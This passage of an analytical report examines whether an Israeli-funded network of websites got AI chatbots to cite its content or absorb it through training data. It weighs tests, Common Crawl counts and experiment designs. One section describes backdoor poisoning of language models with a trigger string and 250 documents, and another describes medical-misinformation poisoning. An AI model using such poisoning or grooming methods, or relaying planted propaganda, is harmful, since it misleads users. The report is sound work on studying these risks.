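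For Novara, Midlane asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity "similar questions", and none of them used Hanover as a source. He did not report the wording of the questions or the number of attempts.

| Test | Prompt | ChatGPT | Claude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 14 August | Neutral questions on Gaza, the Israeli military, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Cited Hanover | Not reported | Cited Hanover |
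| Jerusalem Post, by 21 August | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Not reported | Not reported | Relied heavily on Hanover |
| Novara Media, 21 August | Similar questions, wording not published | No citation | No citation | No citation |

These accounts also don't report whether ChatGPT or Perplexity told users who pays for Hanover. CTech describes a notice at the bottom of the site that names Piro, Havas and the Israeli advertising agency, and Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* points out that the About page doesn't hide the affiliation either. But *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (+972 Magazine, 2026) reports that the site originally claimed to have no external funding. A chatbot that retrieves only the passage answering the user's question can miss the notice, as it can miss Allyvia's.

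The finding that ChatGPT cited Hanover rests on Politico's test alone, though other outlets have repeated it. 404 Media and Responsible Statecraft tested whether AI had written Hanover's articles, not whether chatbots cited them. The Guardian's investigation counted reports, words and repeated phrases. It appears not to have included a chatbot test, and Gizmodo's summary of it mentions none. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists ChatGPT and Perplexity as having cited Hanover, but its two sources are the Politico and Guardian articles.

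### Why the outcomes conflict

Slow indexing can't easily explain why Novara found nothing, because the first test should then have failed and the later ones succeeded. Novara published a week after Politico, when Hanover had at least as many reports online and search engines had had more time to index them.

Publicity is a more plausible explanation. Between 14 and 21 August, several outlets described Hanover as an Israeli government project, and many of them quoted its titles word for word. If someone then asked a chatbot whether Israel had a policy of starvation in Gaza, the search results might have included this coverage alongside Hanover's own pages, which could have led the model to avoid Hanover. The Jerusalem Post's test is some evidence against this, because Perplexity still relied on Hanover. Politico was the first to report on the site, so the Post presumably ran its test after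 that report.

The wording of the questions probably made a larger difference. The Post's prompt nearly duplicated a Hanover title, and few reference-style pages address that question directly. If Midlane asked whether Israel was committing genocide, Hanover had to compete with UN reports, court documents and thousands of news articles. A chatbot may run different searches for two questions that look similar to a person, and so find different pages.

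The testers may also have used different versions or settings of the chatbots. ChatGPT, for example, may have answered some questions without searching the web. Free and paid versions can use different models. Search results vary by country, and Piro wrote Hanover's material for Americans, so it might appear less often in a test in Britain. The accounts don't include any of these details.

Even under identical conditions, the results could have differed by chance, because a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages each time. This variation and the differences in wording are enough to explain the conflict, so Novara's result doesn't show that Politico was wrong or that ChatGPT had stopped citing the site.

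### What Hanover's results imply about the Clock Tower sites

Citations of Hanover are separate from citations of the Clock Tower network, a distinction that matters most for ChatGPT. Politico found the only ChatGPT citations in either set of tests, and they were of Hanover. For Clock Tower, the record still consists of the Washington Examiner's failed attempts and Axios's failed search. Coverage of Hanover has sometimes overstated that record. For instance, Responsible Statecraft wrote in August that chatbots "frequently cite" Parscale's websites, although Drop Site had published examples without measuring how often this happened.

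Hanover's results narrow the possible reasons why testers did not find ChatGPT citing the Clock Tower websites. ChatGPT evidently has no general barrier against obscure new websites, or against sites with a foreign-agent notice in the footer, since it had cited the Hanover site by 14 August, eight days after the site's main burst of publishing began. Either the Clock Tower pages competed less well on the questions testers asked, or nobody published a test with a question they were well suited to answer.

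The titles suggest that competition was part of the explanation. Parscale's sites have published articles called "Israel Had No Choice" and "Israel's Next Step", which few people would type as a question. Hanover uses the questions themselves as titles. Allyvia, the Clock Tower site that Perplexity cited, has an article with a title close to the question Drop Site asked. This evidence is only suggestive, because no one has put the same questions to the same chatbot and compared how often the two campaigns' pages appear.

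Politico's tests of the Hanover Institute included neutral questions about Gaza, whereas the Clock Tower citations that Drop Site documented were about military and technological cooperation. The Hanover tests are therefore better evidence that Israeli-funded pages can become sources for chatbots' answers about the war. But that result came from Piro's much smaller campaign, whose burst of publishing began nine days after Drop Site's report.

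In published tests, only Perplexity cited both campaigns. No account reports a test of Gemini or Copilot on Hanover, though both cited Parscale's sites in July. If they also cited Hanover, that would suggest a general weakness in how they choose sources; otherwise, the more likely explanation would be that Allyvia closely matched Drop Site's questions.

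## Did the material reach training data or the models' memory?

Pages from the Clock Tower network reached Common Crawl, the public archive that many AI developers use for training, but no published evidence shows that any developer trained a model on them. Drop Site went further in July, writing that the sites were "successfully infiltrating the underlying training data". It based this on a count of the network's pages in Common Crawl, questions meant to reveal what chatbots know without searching the web, and a study of how few documents it takes to tamper with a model.

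### The count in Common Crawl

Common Crawl releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month. In the snapshots from January to June 2026, Drop Site found 912 captures of pages from ten of the network's sites. A capture is one archived copy of one page in one snapshot.

| Site | Captures, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paxpoint | 220 |
| Allyvia | 158 |
| Fact Signal | 108 |
| Cognitura | 106 |
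| Justorium | 93 |
| Feeding You Fiction | 1 |
| The other four sites together | 226 |
| Total | 912 |

Drop Site used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to run the search and checked a sample of the results by hand. Common Crawl publishes an index of its snapshots, so the count didn't depend on the model's memory. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the index, says the index has one row per crawled page, including the site's name and the outcome of the crawler's request. Claude Fable presumably wrote and ran a query for the ten site names.

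Drop Site's description of its method does not include the query or the size of the sample it checked, and a careless query could have counted error messages and redirects as pages. Common Crawl warns that measuring its coverage of a single website is "a lot more complicated than you might think". But anyone can repeat the count, so a large error would be easy to catch.

The 912 captures represent fewer than 912 articles, because an article that went online in December could appear in all six snapshots and count six times. If that had happened with every page, the captures would represent only 152 pages. Repeats are normal in Common Crawl. According to *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026), only 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in the June snapshot (23 percent) had addresses new to the crawler. The share was probably higher for the Clock Tower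 sites, which were young and growing. Home pages, topic lists and contact pages also count as captures. The archive probably held a few hundred distinct articles from the network, but the number of captures isn't enough to tell whether there were two hundred or seven hundred.

As a share of the archive, this is tiny. The January snapshot held 2.30 billion pages, and Common Crawl gives 2.10, 1.97, 2.19, 2.16 and 2.10 billion for February through June. The six add up to 12.82 billion, so the network's share is:

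912 / 12,820,000,000 ≈ 0.00000007, or about one capture in 14 million.

The crawler doesn't seem to have captured the sites unusually often either. The June snapshot covered 33.6 million registered domains, with an average of about 62 pages each, while the ten Clock Tower sites averaged 15 captures a month. The comparison is rough because a few huge websites pull the general average up.

Drop Site called the total a "drop in the bucket", but the share of the whole archive is a poor measure of possible influence because most of its 12.82 billion captures have nothing to do with Israel. A model learns about US-Israeli technology cooperation mainly from pages that discuss it, and the network's articles might be a noticeable part of those. Drop Site's count doesn't include the number of other pages on any subject, which would be a more useful denominator.

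DFRLab found that by November 2025 Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 English-language pieces from the pro-Russian Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. That is more than 40 times the Clock Tower total. The Clock Tower count could also grow quickly if the crawler gave the sites a higher value.

### From an archived page to a trained model

Common Crawl is a sensible place to look for the Clock Tower X material. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes The Atlantic's Alex Reisner, who reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have all used the archive to train language models. Drop Site reported that it supplied 80 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that figure is weak evidence of what OpenAI uses now.

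Outsiders can observe few of the steps between a captured page and a trained model.

| Step | What happens | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving | Common Crawl copies the page | The copy itself, because the archive is public |
| Selection | A developer chooses which snapshots to use, if any | Usually nothing |
| Filtering | Software discards pages that look like spam, unsafe material or poor writing | Usually nothing |
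| Deduplication | Software removes repeated copies | Usually nothing |
| Training cutoff | The developer stops adding new text | The date, if the developer publishes it |
| Training | The model's internal numbers change slightly with each batch of text | Only the finished model's answers |

Some research groups publish their training text, which anyone could search for Allyvia or Paxpoint. The companies behind the five chatbots that Drop Site tested don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't see how they selected, filtered or deduplicated it.

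The Clock Tower pages might do well in quality filters, which tend to score clean English, clear headings and footnotes highly. Other filters use lists of unwanted sites, and a developer who had read the Washington Examiner's article in March could have put all eleven sites on such a list. Deduplication would shrink the 912 captures toward the number of distinct articles, and some versions would also remove the sponsor notice.

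Archiving a web page doesn't always preserve the article's text. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, the code that many websites use to load their contents. When DFRLab opened captures of several sites from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, it found no article text. Opening the Clock Tower captures would show whether they have the same problem, and Drop Site's hand check may have covered this.

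DFRLab also tested what a model had retained from archived propaganda. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives and hasn't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times before the model's cutoff. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them.

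So the number of captures is a poor predictor of what a model retains. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site, or the site's articles may have appeared in too few copies for the model to memorize. The RT article may also have been on other websites, giving the model more copies than the 17 DFRLab counted. A model can learn a claim without being able to recite the article it came from, so the failed attempts don't prove that Reliable Russian News had no effect. But they do show that thousands of archived pages can leave no detectable trace, and the Clock Tower network had only 912 captures.

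The network began publishing in the autumn of 2025, and Drop Site dates its arrival in Common Crawl to early 2026, so a model with an earlier training cutoff can't have learned anything from the sites. In early January 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*, a version of ChatGPT that Wired had tested had a cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months earlier. With the same delay, a chatbot tested in July 2026 would have a cutoff of around March 2025, half a year before the campaign started. Delays vary, and some models in use in July may well have had cutoffs in 2026. The accounts of Drop Site's tests don't give the model versions, which would have made this simple to check.

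OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), an entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, describes AI systems and "their training data being deliberately manipulated". The entry is labeled "AI generated", and the OECD asks readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view. The evidence doesn't establish any manipulation of training data, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the data includes the network's pages. The entry also says the campaign directly affected the systems' outputs, and classes it as an incident for that reason, but a count of archived pages can't establish that effect either.

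### Drop Site's tests without web search

Drop Site also tried to test the models' memory by asking chatbots questions that did not appear to trigger a web search and looking for the network's information in the answers. NoonPost reports a stronger pattern in Gemini and Copilot, some signs in Perplexity, and none in ChatGPT or Claude. Its summary does not include the prompts, the number of attempts or what Drop Site counted as the network's information.

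If the models answered from memory, this result would be better evidence than the Common Crawl count, because it concerns the models themselves. But at least two other things could have produced it.

One is hidden retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web, or draws on a stored copy of earlier search results, without showing the user any links. Users also can't easily predict when a chatbot will search. In Wired's test in early January, ChatGPT denied that the United States had attacked Venezuela. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer because this time it had searched, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Perplexity is especially hard to test for memory because it is built around web search.

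Retrieval alone can also produce a lot of repetition. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined questions with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. The organization attributes this to the models searching for pages and finding only those sites, an explanation that doesn't require any change to the training data.

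Drop Site's results fit rather well with hidden retrieval, in which chatbots quietly search the web during the memory test. The three chatbots that showed signs of the network's information, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, are the same three that cited its sites when asked about technological cooperation. ChatGPT and Claude showed no signs, and no published test has found either citing the network. Training could also produce this pattern, but only if the three companies that ranked the sites highly in search had also happened to train on them.

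Copilot's results are even harder to explain by training. Microsoft originally built Copilot on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has since added others. If the version Drop Site tested ran on an OpenAI model, it shared its training with some version of ChatGPT, and Bing is a more likely reason than memory for the difference between the two chatbots.

The other possibility is that the models learned the same claims elsewhere. Drop Site mentions a Paxpoint article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations, and a Fact Signal article denying that Israel's actions amount to genocide. Israeli officials made similar arguments long before the network existed, so a model trained entirely on text from before October 2025 would be able to repeat them. Even closely matching wording may only mean that the model and the site drew on the same government statement.

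A better test would ask about details that appear only on the network's sites, such as an unusual statistic or a mistake. It would put the same questions to a model with a training cutoff before October 2025. If that model gave the same answers, the sites couldn't be the reason. The test would also use the companies' programming interfaces, where a developer can leave out the search tool, instead of the public apps.

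For comparison, Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search off. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74 percent of responses about stories from their training windows. Even with that many stories, the researchers wrote only that the results were "consistent with" the models having taken in Canadian journalism. Drop Site's tests, as NoonPost describes them, support only a weaker conclusion.

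### What the 250-document study tested

Drop Site answered the objection that 912 captures are too few to matter by citing an October 2025 study. The study found that about 250 malicious documents can create a "backdoor" in a language model, whatever the size of the model or its training data. The network's captures exceed that number more than three times over, though its distinct articles may not.

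For the study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added a small number of poisoned documents to the training text. Each one began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn that gibberish follows the trigger.

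The trained models produced nonsense when a prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally when it didn't. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

The effect in the study depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. A share as small as one capture in 14 million is therefore not enough to dismiss Drop Site's concern.

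But the experiment is very different from changing a model's answers about Gaza. The trigger was a string that appeared almost nowhere else, so no other document trained the model to respond to it differently. "Gaza" appears in a vast number of documents that contradict the network's articles, and 250 of the network's articles would have to outweigh them all. The poisoned documents also repeated a single crude pattern, whereas the Clock Tower articles cover military aid, Iran, trade, cultural ties such as archaeology, and many other topics in varied wording.

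The researchers also put their documents directly into the training text, so selection and filtering couldn't keep them out. The backdoor changed the models' answers only when someone typed the trigger, but a campaign to influence public opinion would have to change the answers to ordinary questions from people who have never heard of the campaign. Anthropic cautioned that it was unclear whether the finding would hold for larger models or for more complex behavior than producing gibberish.

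DFRLab paraphrased the study more loosely than Drop Site did, writing that 250 documents are enough "to compromise the answers" of very large models. That wording suggests that a model's answers become unreliable in general, but the experiment demonstrated a hidden response to one rare string, in models much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter Llama that DFRLab used.

### Can a little text change factual or political answers?

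An experiment on medical misinformation is closer to the concern about Gaza because it involved no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training text with about 2,000 machine-written articles containing false claims about vaccines. The model then produced 4.8 percent more harmful medical content. Evidently, a fairly small amount of false text can shift a model's ordinary answers on a subject at least slightly.

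The Clock Tower network's share of the six Common Crawl snapshots is about 140 times smaller than that 0.001 percent dose, though one figure counts pages and the other counts text. Filtering could narrow the gap, but even if a developer discarded nine pages in ten and kept every Clock Tower page, the network's share would still be about 14 times smaller than the dose. The network's articles also cover many subjects, while the vaccine articles concentrated on one.

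Training data may affect chatbots' answers about political opinions differently from their answers about medical facts. People disagree about whether military aid to Israel benefits Americans, and after the initial training, companies train their chatbots to handle such questions cautiously, which could reduce or hide a small shift in their answers. The 2026 studies of Russian propaganda don't settle this question. Global Disinformation Index measured what models repeated after finding pages through search. DFRLab tested whether a model could recite articles, and predicted that the Pravda material would "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that interest Moscow. It couldn't test that prediction because most Pravda articles were published after the Llama model's training cutoff of December 2023.

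The Clock Tower material has the same timing problem, and any effect from training is more likely to appear in future models than in those Drop Site questioned in July. The archived pages will still be available, because Common Crawl doesn't edit its archive files after publication. If a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the addresses out of later snapshots and hides them in its public search tools. It has released five more snapshots since June, each with more than 2.1 billion pages, while the network kept publishing. Once an open base model trained on text from 2026 is available, researchers could repeat DFRLab's experiment with the opening sentence of a Paxpoint article.

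## Did the sites change what the chatbots said?

No published test shows that the Clock Tower sites changed a chatbot's answer. The tests show that some chatbots cite the sites, and coverage of the campaign often treats those citations as proof of influence. But a chatbot can cite a site or repeat its claims and still give the same answer it would have given if the site hadn't existed. Israel is presumably paying for influence, which is harder to demonstrate than citation or repetition.

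Drop Site conflated citation with influence. Its examples showed chatbots listing the sites as sources, but the text on the Quincy Institute's site describes answers "manipulated by Parscale on behalf of the Israeli government". Perplexity's answer was manipulated only if it would have been different without Allyvia.

### Perplexity's "Yes"

Perplexity gave a one-word answer, "Yes", to the question on military cooperation and listed Allyvia as its top source. This proves that Perplexity cited the site. It is poor evidence that Perplexity repeated the site's content, because "Yes" agrees with Allyvia's position but contains no phrase, statistic or argument traceable to the site. It is even weaker evidence that Allyvia influenced the answer, since Perplexity could have arrived at "Yes" in several other ways.

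The question's wording favors that answer. Drop Site asked whether it is "beneficial" for the United States to "enhance" cooperation, and almost any alliance has some benefit. A critic of military aid could agree that the United States gains intelligence and missile-defense technology from Israel and still think the drawbacks are greater. Slanted wording can also affect which sources a chatbot finds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and that questions biased in Russia's favor were more likely to produce such citations.

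Perplexity's model may also have been likely to answer "Yes" before it searched. American governments of both parties have called the alliance beneficial for decades, so the view is common in any model's training text. The other pages Perplexity found may have contained the same view.

A data void would explain why Allyvia came first. But if Allyvia had not existed, another advocate's page might have taken its place, and Perplexity might still have answered "Yes". In that case, the campaign would have changed only the link under the answer.

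How strongly a single "Yes" from Perplexity suggests that Allyvia influenced the answer depends on how often Perplexity would say yes without Allyvia. Suppose, for illustration, that it would say yes 100 percent of the time with Allyvia and 90 percent of the time without it. The answer Drop Site got would then be only 1.11 times as likely with Allyvia as without it (1.00 / 0.90). If Perplexity would say yes only 5 percent of the time without Allyvia, the same answer would be 20 times as likely with it, and much stronger evidence. Nobody has published how Perplexity answers the question without Allyvia, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

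### An experiment with the sites blocked

Finding out would require asking the same questions with the sites available and with them blocked, then comparing the answers over many sessions. NoonPost, which is openly hostile to Israel and calls it "the occupation", made this point in August. It had no reason to play down the campaign, but it concluded that the published tests confirm that chatbots cited the sites and don't measure whether the sites influenced their answers.

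A good version of the experiment would use neutral questions, written before anyone has seen a result. "How does military cooperation with Israel affect the United States?" is better than a question about benefits. The testers would put each question to a chatbot in many fresh sessions, and randomly assign each session to normal search or a search that excluded every site in the network. They would run both kinds of session over the same days, so that a news event in Gaza would affect them equally. When a site is blocked, the next page in the search results takes its place, as it would if the site had never existed.

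The testers would then remove all links and site names from the answers before giving the answers to scorers who don't know which search produced which one. Otherwise, a scorer who saw Allyvia's name might read bias into an ordinary sentence.

The scorers would need a scale, because a source can shift an answer without reversing it. They could follow the example of a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it put 75 questions to 60 models in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings, and scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the model repeated Russian talking points. The scorer was Claude Opus 4.5, which disinformation experts had checked. Claude models also scored highest, so an experiment on Israel would do better with a scorer unrelated to any of the chatbots it tests.

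Comparing answers with and without the sites blocked would show only the sites' influence through web search, because any effect from training data would be present in both sets of answers.

The closest published experiment concerns Russia. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched pairs of answers with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the share of answers that agreed with the Russian claim changed little, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The organization promotes exclusion lists as a remedy, so this result went against its interests.

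The result is suggestive, but the sample was too small to show that the sites had no influence. With 34 answers on each side, the gap between 10 and 13 answers is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. If the sites made no difference, one possible reason is that pages outside the list carried the same statements from Russian officials. That could easily happen with Allyvia, because many American think tanks and politicians make the same arguments.

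In the same study, Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used. A count of citations would miss any Clock Tower page that a chatbot used without linking to it.

### How much a small test can prove

One citation doesn't reveal how often a chatbot cites the sites, and even 30 attempts without a citation leave a fairly high rate possible. If a chatbot cites the network in 10 percent of its answers, the chance of seeing no citation in 30 independent trials is:

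0.90^30 ≈ 0.04

That is just under the 5 percent that researchers usually treat as the cutoff for plausible bad luck. Thirty failures therefore rule out rates above roughly 10 percent but leave every lower rate possible. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Lower rates still matter for a popular chatbot, because if a million people asked a question and 5 percent of the answers cited a site, the site would appear 50,000 times.

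Measuring influence takes many more sessions because it requires comparing two rates. The table uses an assumed baseline in which half of the answers favor Israel's position when the sites are blocked. It gives the number of sessions needed to detect an increase from that baseline four times out of five, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Favorable answers with the sites available | Sessions needed with the sites available, and again with them blocked |
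|---|---|
| 70% | about 90 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 52% | about 9,800 |

The smallest increase may be the most realistic. If a chatbot finds the network's pages in 10% of sessions, and the pages change the answer in 20% of those, the overall change is 2 percentage points. Testers could save effort by using only questions for which the sites normally appear, but their result would apply only to those questions.

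Asking a chatbot the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but the result may not hold for other questions. The Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Some answers said there was no evidence of it, while others stated it as fact, so a reporter who asked only once could have received and published either claim.

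### "It's working" and "flailing"

Drop Site reports that disinformation experts think the campaign is working, but it doesn't name them or give their reasons in that sentence, and neither does NoonPost's long summary of the investigation. The tests support the experts if they meant that chatbots cite the sites. They had little evidence if they meant that the sites changed the chatbots' answers, because Drop Site isn't known to have run a comparison with the sites blocked.

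There is still a reasonable case for Drop Site's reading. A chatbot that searches the web writes its answer largely from the pages it finds, so a page at the top of the results probably influences at least the wording. If only one side has written about a subject, the whole answer can come from that side's pages. The network has probably affected some answers this way, but it is unknown how many, or whether any reached a different conclusion.

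+972 Magazine, a left-wing magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, took a different view in October with its headline "Israel's flailing chatbot army". The article opens with political arguments. Aharon Porath writes that Israel's standing in world opinion has plummeted, and the subtitle adds that the country can no longer rely on traditional lobbying. Both points suggest that Israel is desperate, but a desperate government can still buy an effective campaign. Ynet's July report of frustration in Jerusalem is more direct evidence of failure, though it concerned Parscale's wider work and not the chatbots in particular.

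Both outlets are critical of Israel, so their politics don't explain the disagreement. Drop Site was exposing a threat, and its story is stronger if the campaign worked. Parscale's team, for commercial reasons, also says the campaign is succeeding. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*: Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and alarmed coverage can help them do it.

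### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

Researchers have done much more testing on the Pravda network, the pro-Russian group of news sites that DFRLab found in Common Crawl, than on Parscale's sites. They still disagree about whether the network manipulates chatbots or merely turns up where better sources are missing.

Concern began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with text in the hope that chatbots will absorb it through training or search.

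Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, that the prompts were obscure, and that it had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They used four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

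Only 21 of the answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) referred to a Pravda site. Just four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so a count of citations would have been a bad guide to what these chatbots told their users. The other 30 answers that referred to Pravda didn't endorse the claim, but about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which can make a settled matter look open.

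All 34 references came in response to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had written to match specific Pravda stories. Three of the 13 questions were about broad, widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to those referred to Pravda. If the network had groomed the models, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The researchers attributed the references to data voids.

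The study acknowledges that it used few questions, took place on a single day, and can't exclude every other explanation. Later work on citations partly agrees with it. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, ISD's study also found that the topic mattered far more than the language of the question. Chatbots linked to pro-Kremlin sources much more often when asked about NATO or peace talks than when asked about Ukrainian refugees.

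In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote NewsGuard's Pravda report, defends the more alarming view that Russia, China and Iran exploit such gaps to seed falsehoods in chatbots. The Manchester and Bern results don't necessarily contradict this, because a government can create a data void by inventing a story. Serious newspapers don't cover events that didn't happen, so searches return only the invented version. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids are artificial, but researchers still disagree about how often ordinary users encounter them and whether the propaganda has any effect beyond search.

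An invented story also makes influence easier to prove. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that several chatbots confirmed a claim that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had staged drone incidents at airports to increase demand for military spending, and that they cited Pravda articles. A chatbot is unlikely to have invented that on its own. Most of what Allyvia publishes is ordinary pro-Israel argument that a chatbot could find in many other places, so Perplexity's "Yes" can't be traced to Allyvia in the same way.

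Parscale's campaign nonetheless has something in common with the Pravda case. The documented Clock Tower citations came from narrow questions about cooperation, where good sources are scarce. Copilot, which cited the Clock Tower sites in July 2026, also produced nearly all of the Pravda references in April 2025. These facts suggest that the question asked and the chatbot's search system matter more than the size of the propaganda network.

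### NewsGuard's 2026 audits

Chatbots still repeat state-backed falsehoods fairly often, according to the audits that NewsGuard published in 2026.

| What NewsGuard tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 11 leading chatbots on false claims in the news (January) | Repeated more than 28% |
| Claude on pro-Kremlin claims, in typical users' wording (late April) | Repeated 15% |
| Mistral's Le Chat on state-sponsored claims about the Iran war | Repeated half |
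| Leading chatbots on pro-China claims | Repeated 33% in Mandarin, 24% in English |
| Seven Chinese chatbots on pro-China claims (August) | Failed to debunk 53% |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because failing to debunk a claim is a looser standard than repeating it and the audits used different claims. Some samples are also very small. For the Claude audit, NewsGuard used ten Russian and ten Iranian claims, with three prompts for each: an innocent one, a leading one and one in the voice of a propagandist. If it put each prompt to Claude once, the 15 percent for typical users comes from 3 answers out of 20, and the true rate could be from about 3 to 38 percent.

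NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells data filters meant to stop chatbots from repeating false claims. In its test of two of these filters, leading chatbots repeated false claims 20 percent of the time, and a model using the filters repeated none. The test doesn't isolate the influence of the sources, although it resembles the blocked-source experiment. The filtered model also debunked claims, which suggests that the filters gave it information as well as removing bad sources.

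Chatbots have continued to cite state propaganda despite such audits. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had again found mainstream chatbots citing Russian material under European sanctions.

NewsGuard's method would cover only part of the Clock Tower material because it works with provably false claims, such as a report of a battle that never took place. Whether military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States is a matter of judgment, and an article can push readers toward one side using only true statements. To detect that, an audit would have to score which arguments a chatbot's answer includes and leaves out.

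### What the sites compete with on Gaza

On the war itself, Parscale's sites have to compete with large news organizations. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source* reported that Al Jazeera, which is funded by the Qatari state, was one of the two top sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet that strongly supports Israel, calls Al Jazeera "virulently anti-Israel."

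Its evidence is weak because it asked the chatbots which sources they use instead of counting the links in their answers. ChatGPT, for example, gave a "rough breakdown" of the outlets it had cited most in the past month, with Al Jazeera and Reuters at the top. A chatbot normally can't access its conversations with other users, so ChatGPT probably generated a plausible list. Gemini's statement that it leaves out pro-Israel outlets because they engage in public relations has the same weakness.

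The general picture is still believable. Al Jazeera publishes a great deal of free English-language coverage of Gaza, while many of its competitors keep chatbots out. In September 2024, NewsGuard found that 67 percent of top news sites asked AI companies not to crawl them. Chatbots can therefore have access to much less coverage of a subject than human readers do, which helps any publisher that welcomes crawlers, including Al Jazeera and Parscale.

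The Free Beacon also recorded what the chatbots said about the war. ChatGPT said that the evidence of genocide in Gaza "is strong and increases over time", while noting that no court had made a binding ruling. Gemini described a "strong international consensus" that Israel's actions had caused famine. Fact Signal argues against the genocide charge, so if the network were changing answers about Gaza, the change should appear in answers like ChatGPT's. No published test of the network has repeated these questions. If a newer version of ChatGPT gave a milder answer, the cause could be Parscale's work, a change OpenAI made to the model, or a court ruling. Only a comparison with the sites blocked could separate the effect of Parscale's work from the other two.

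## How the AI companies responded

Only Anthropic and Perplexity appear to have answered journalists' questions about the Clock Tower campaign, and neither announced any action against the sites. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Perplexity has blocked the sites, ranked them lower or labeled them as Israeli government material.

The earliest known inquiry dates from October 2025, a month after the first reports of the contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that puts allegations to companies and publishes their answers, contacted OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Havas and Market Brew, according to its *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create 'pro-Israel' content*. It asked about the use of AI tools to make social media content more pro-Israel, and about safeguards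 against such manipulation. Only TikTok replied. Nobody had yet published a test of whether chatbots cited the sites, so the questions OpenAI and Alphabet left unanswered were fairly general and not about their chatbots' sources.

| Who asked | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Perplexity | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Centre, October 2025 | No reply | No reply | Not on its list | Not on its list | Not on its list |
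| Washington Examiner, March 2026 | No reply | Declined to comment | Replied | No contact reported | No contact reported |
| Drop Site, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Replied | Unclear |

### Perplexity

Drop Site's report of 28 July included Perplexity's reply. According to Correio do Brasil, Beejoli Shah, speaking for the company, said that its product gives people answers with citations and links from several sources so they can go to the original text and reach their own conclusions.

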